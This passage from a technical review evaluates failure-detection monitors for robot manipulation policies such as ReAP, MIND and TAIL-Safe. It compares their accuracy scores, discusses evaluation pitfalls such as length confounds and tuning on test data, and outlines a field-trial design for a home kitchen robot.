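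On the real robot, operators stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in those recordings show the failure. In simulated attempts with OpenVLA, which ran to the time limit, about 65% of frames did. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak hardware results to these short recordings. When they cut the simulated data to the same number of attempts as on the robot, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, which is good evidence that sample size alone doesn't explain the gap between simulation and hardware. It also suggests that long stretches after a failure, when a warning is less useful, may raise the simulated scores.

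The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned MIND's record into a short note, which correctly described what went wrong in 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could check and in 4 of 10 cup failures. It described at most 2 of the 8 successful cup attempts as normal.

### ReAP: the same recordings for every monitor

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a robot with two PIPER arms and three cameras. In 40 test attempts at each task, the robot failed 16 times at folding cloth, 10 times at stacking plates and 20 times at putting cubes in a container. They used separate attempts to train the monitor, choose its settings and set its thresholds, which makes the test results more credible.

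ReAP's alarms did not affect what the robot did, so the researchers could later run the other monitors on the same recordings and test every monitor on the same failures. The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy.

| Monitor | Cloth | Plates | Cubes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *SAFE*, step by step | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| logpZO | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
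| Random network distillation | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| STAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

ReAP had the highest average score, 0.804, but most of its lead over *SAFE* comes from the cubes. On the plates, the two differ by less than one point, while catching one more of the ten failures would raise a method's score by five. *SAFE* did slightly better than ReAP with the cloth on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

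FIPER performed close to chance on the cloth task, although it did well in its developers' own hardware tests. Those tests used small policies trained for one task, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to value tests by other groups.

The figures are averages over five threshold settings, with nominal false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%, but a robot maker has to choose one. Each real-robot task also had its own monitor, trained on attempts at that task, so the results don't show how ReAP would handle a new task on hardware. In simulation with OpenVLA, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.77 on tasks it had trained on and 0.68 on three tasks withheld from training.

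### Why a good score can mislead

**Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones.** In a simulated test set, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found a median of 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures, and the step count alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. A score that rises by 0.1 at every step, whatever the robot does, would reach 1.3 in a typical success and 2.8 in a typical failure, so a threshold of 2 would seem to detect failures well. STAC and the step-by-step version of *SAFE* both add up scores over time, so their scores can also rise just because an attempt lasts longer.

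To check whether a monitor is only tracking how long an attempt has lasted, researchers can compare attempts after the same number of steps or test the monitor against a simple clock. Ahmed and colleagues tried a clock that raised an alarm once an attempt had outlasted 95% of successes. In simulation, its median alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND, so MIND was doing more than measuring time in those tests. On the real robot, failed attempts were stopped early, which can also give away the outcome by making their recordings unusually short.

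**Researchers sometimes use the test results to choose settings.** Römer and colleagues did this with FIPER. Ahmed and colleagues fixed MIND's versions before training any of them, which is better, but then highlighted the best results. If five monitors each have a true AUROC of 0.70, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest measured score will be about 0.82 on average. This inflation is smaller when the monitors share the same test attempts, as MIND's versions did, but MIND's 0.84 is still probably too high.

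**Researchers introduce the changes deliberately.** In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues set the strength of each harmful change so that the policy failed as close to 40% of the time as possible. This is a practical way to collect failures, but a working robot may face milder changes, several changes at once, or one that researchers did not anticipate.

The tests use task failure as a proxy for harm. Zhang and colleagues, for example, label an attempt a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task, so leaving a plate beside the rack counts the same as dropping it on someone's foot.

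A smaller concern is that time limits may cause slow successes to be counted as failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests whether world models reproduce the failures of robot policies, gave extra time to 3,500 failed attempts generated by such models. Only 17 then succeeded, though the result might differ on real robots.

Testing a detector on recorded runs doesn't show what happens after an alarm. A robot may drop a mug as it stops, or fail to resume properly. The main weakness of the method compared with PATCH was that it often failed to detect that the path was clear again, which a count of correct first alarms on recordings would not have revealed.

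Live tests have the opposite problem, because once the robot stops, nobody knows whether it would have failed. Comparing groups of attempts with and without the monitor avoids this. *ForkCast* (2026) compares a real two-armed robot's success rates with and without a system that predicts trouble and tries to recover. TAIL-Safe's hardware test has the same design.

### TAIL-Safe: practising failure in a digital twin

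Ahmed and Begum avoid collecting failures on a real arm by building a digital twin, a realistic 3D copy of the scene, from 100 photographs. This takes about 20 minutes. They then run the policy in this copy about 500 times per task while moving objects and disturbing the robot's actions. About 40% of these attempts fail.

The monitor gives each moment a score *h*, which is positive if the task still looks achievable. The score combines three checks: whether the object is in view, whether its image features resemble those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network changes the weights of these checks as the task progresses, because the gripper normally hides the object during a grasp.

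A second network, *Q*, estimates the worst score still to come:

*Q(s_t, a_t) = min( h(s_t, a_t), γ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) )*

The factor γ is 0.99, so later problems count slightly less. If the scores over the next three steps are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, *Q* is about −0.2 at the first step, even though the score there is still positive. When *Q* is negative, the system raises it by making up to ten small changes to the planned action.

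A real Franka arm had to pick a particular sweet out of clutter in one task and move an object into a bowl in the other. It attempted each task 50 times with the monitor and 50 times without. With the monitor, the success rate rose from a reported 25% to 100% on the first task and from 20% to 100% on the second. The 25% can't be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes, but rounding can't explain so large an improvement.

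This is strong evidence that corrections learned in a twin can help on hardware, but weaker evidence that the monitor would detect that the robot had left its validated conditions, because the real objects moved within the same limits as in the twin (5 cm and 30°). Ahmed and Begum warn that predictions become unreliable beyond those limits. The summary in their conference record describes situations in which success is "guaranteed", but the full paper claims only "empirical" assurance.

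The detection results should also be treated with caution. The paper reports that the method caught 99.2% of failures in 270 attempts, but it gives the same total and the same mix of successes and failures for the data used to train the weighting network, so the test may include training data. The paper also gives the warning time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. The robot might have time to respond to the longer warning but not the shorter one.

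The twin copies how things look but not friction or contact forces. It had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. A twin could be useful for practising with a moved rack, but it is a poor substitute for real tests of a slipping mug.

### What a convincing field trial would measure

The maker of the kitchen robot would need to test it in ordinary homes. Before the trial, the maker should settle the policy, monitor and thresholds, keep them unchanged throughout, and define which events count as hazards and when each one begins. People who can't see the monitor's output should then review the recordings, including a random sample of those without alarms, because hazards the monitor missed could otherwise go unnoticed.

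The trial should report:

- hazards and actual harm per 1,000 hours, separately from failed tasks
- the share of hazards detected early enough to prevent harm
- the time from the start of each hazard until the robot is safe
- false alarms per day and the minutes people spend dealing with them
- what happens after each alarm, including harm caused by stopping

For low-risk tasks, the robot could act on alarms in a randomly chosen half of attempts and only record them in the other half. The record-only attempts would show which alarms were true, and comparing the two halves would show whether acting on alarms helps. A laser scanner should protect people throughout. If the monitor cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the maker needs about 2,300 attempts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

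Measuring the detection rate takes longer. The maker needs about 140 failures to estimate a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points. At a 2% failure rate, collecting that many takes about 7,000 tasks, or 35 days for one robot doing 200 tasks a day. Spreading the tasks over many homes would be more informative, because failures in one kitchen are likely to resemble each other.

Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare injuries. If nobody is hurt in 7,000 independent tasks, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 tasks, or one injury every 12 days for this robot.
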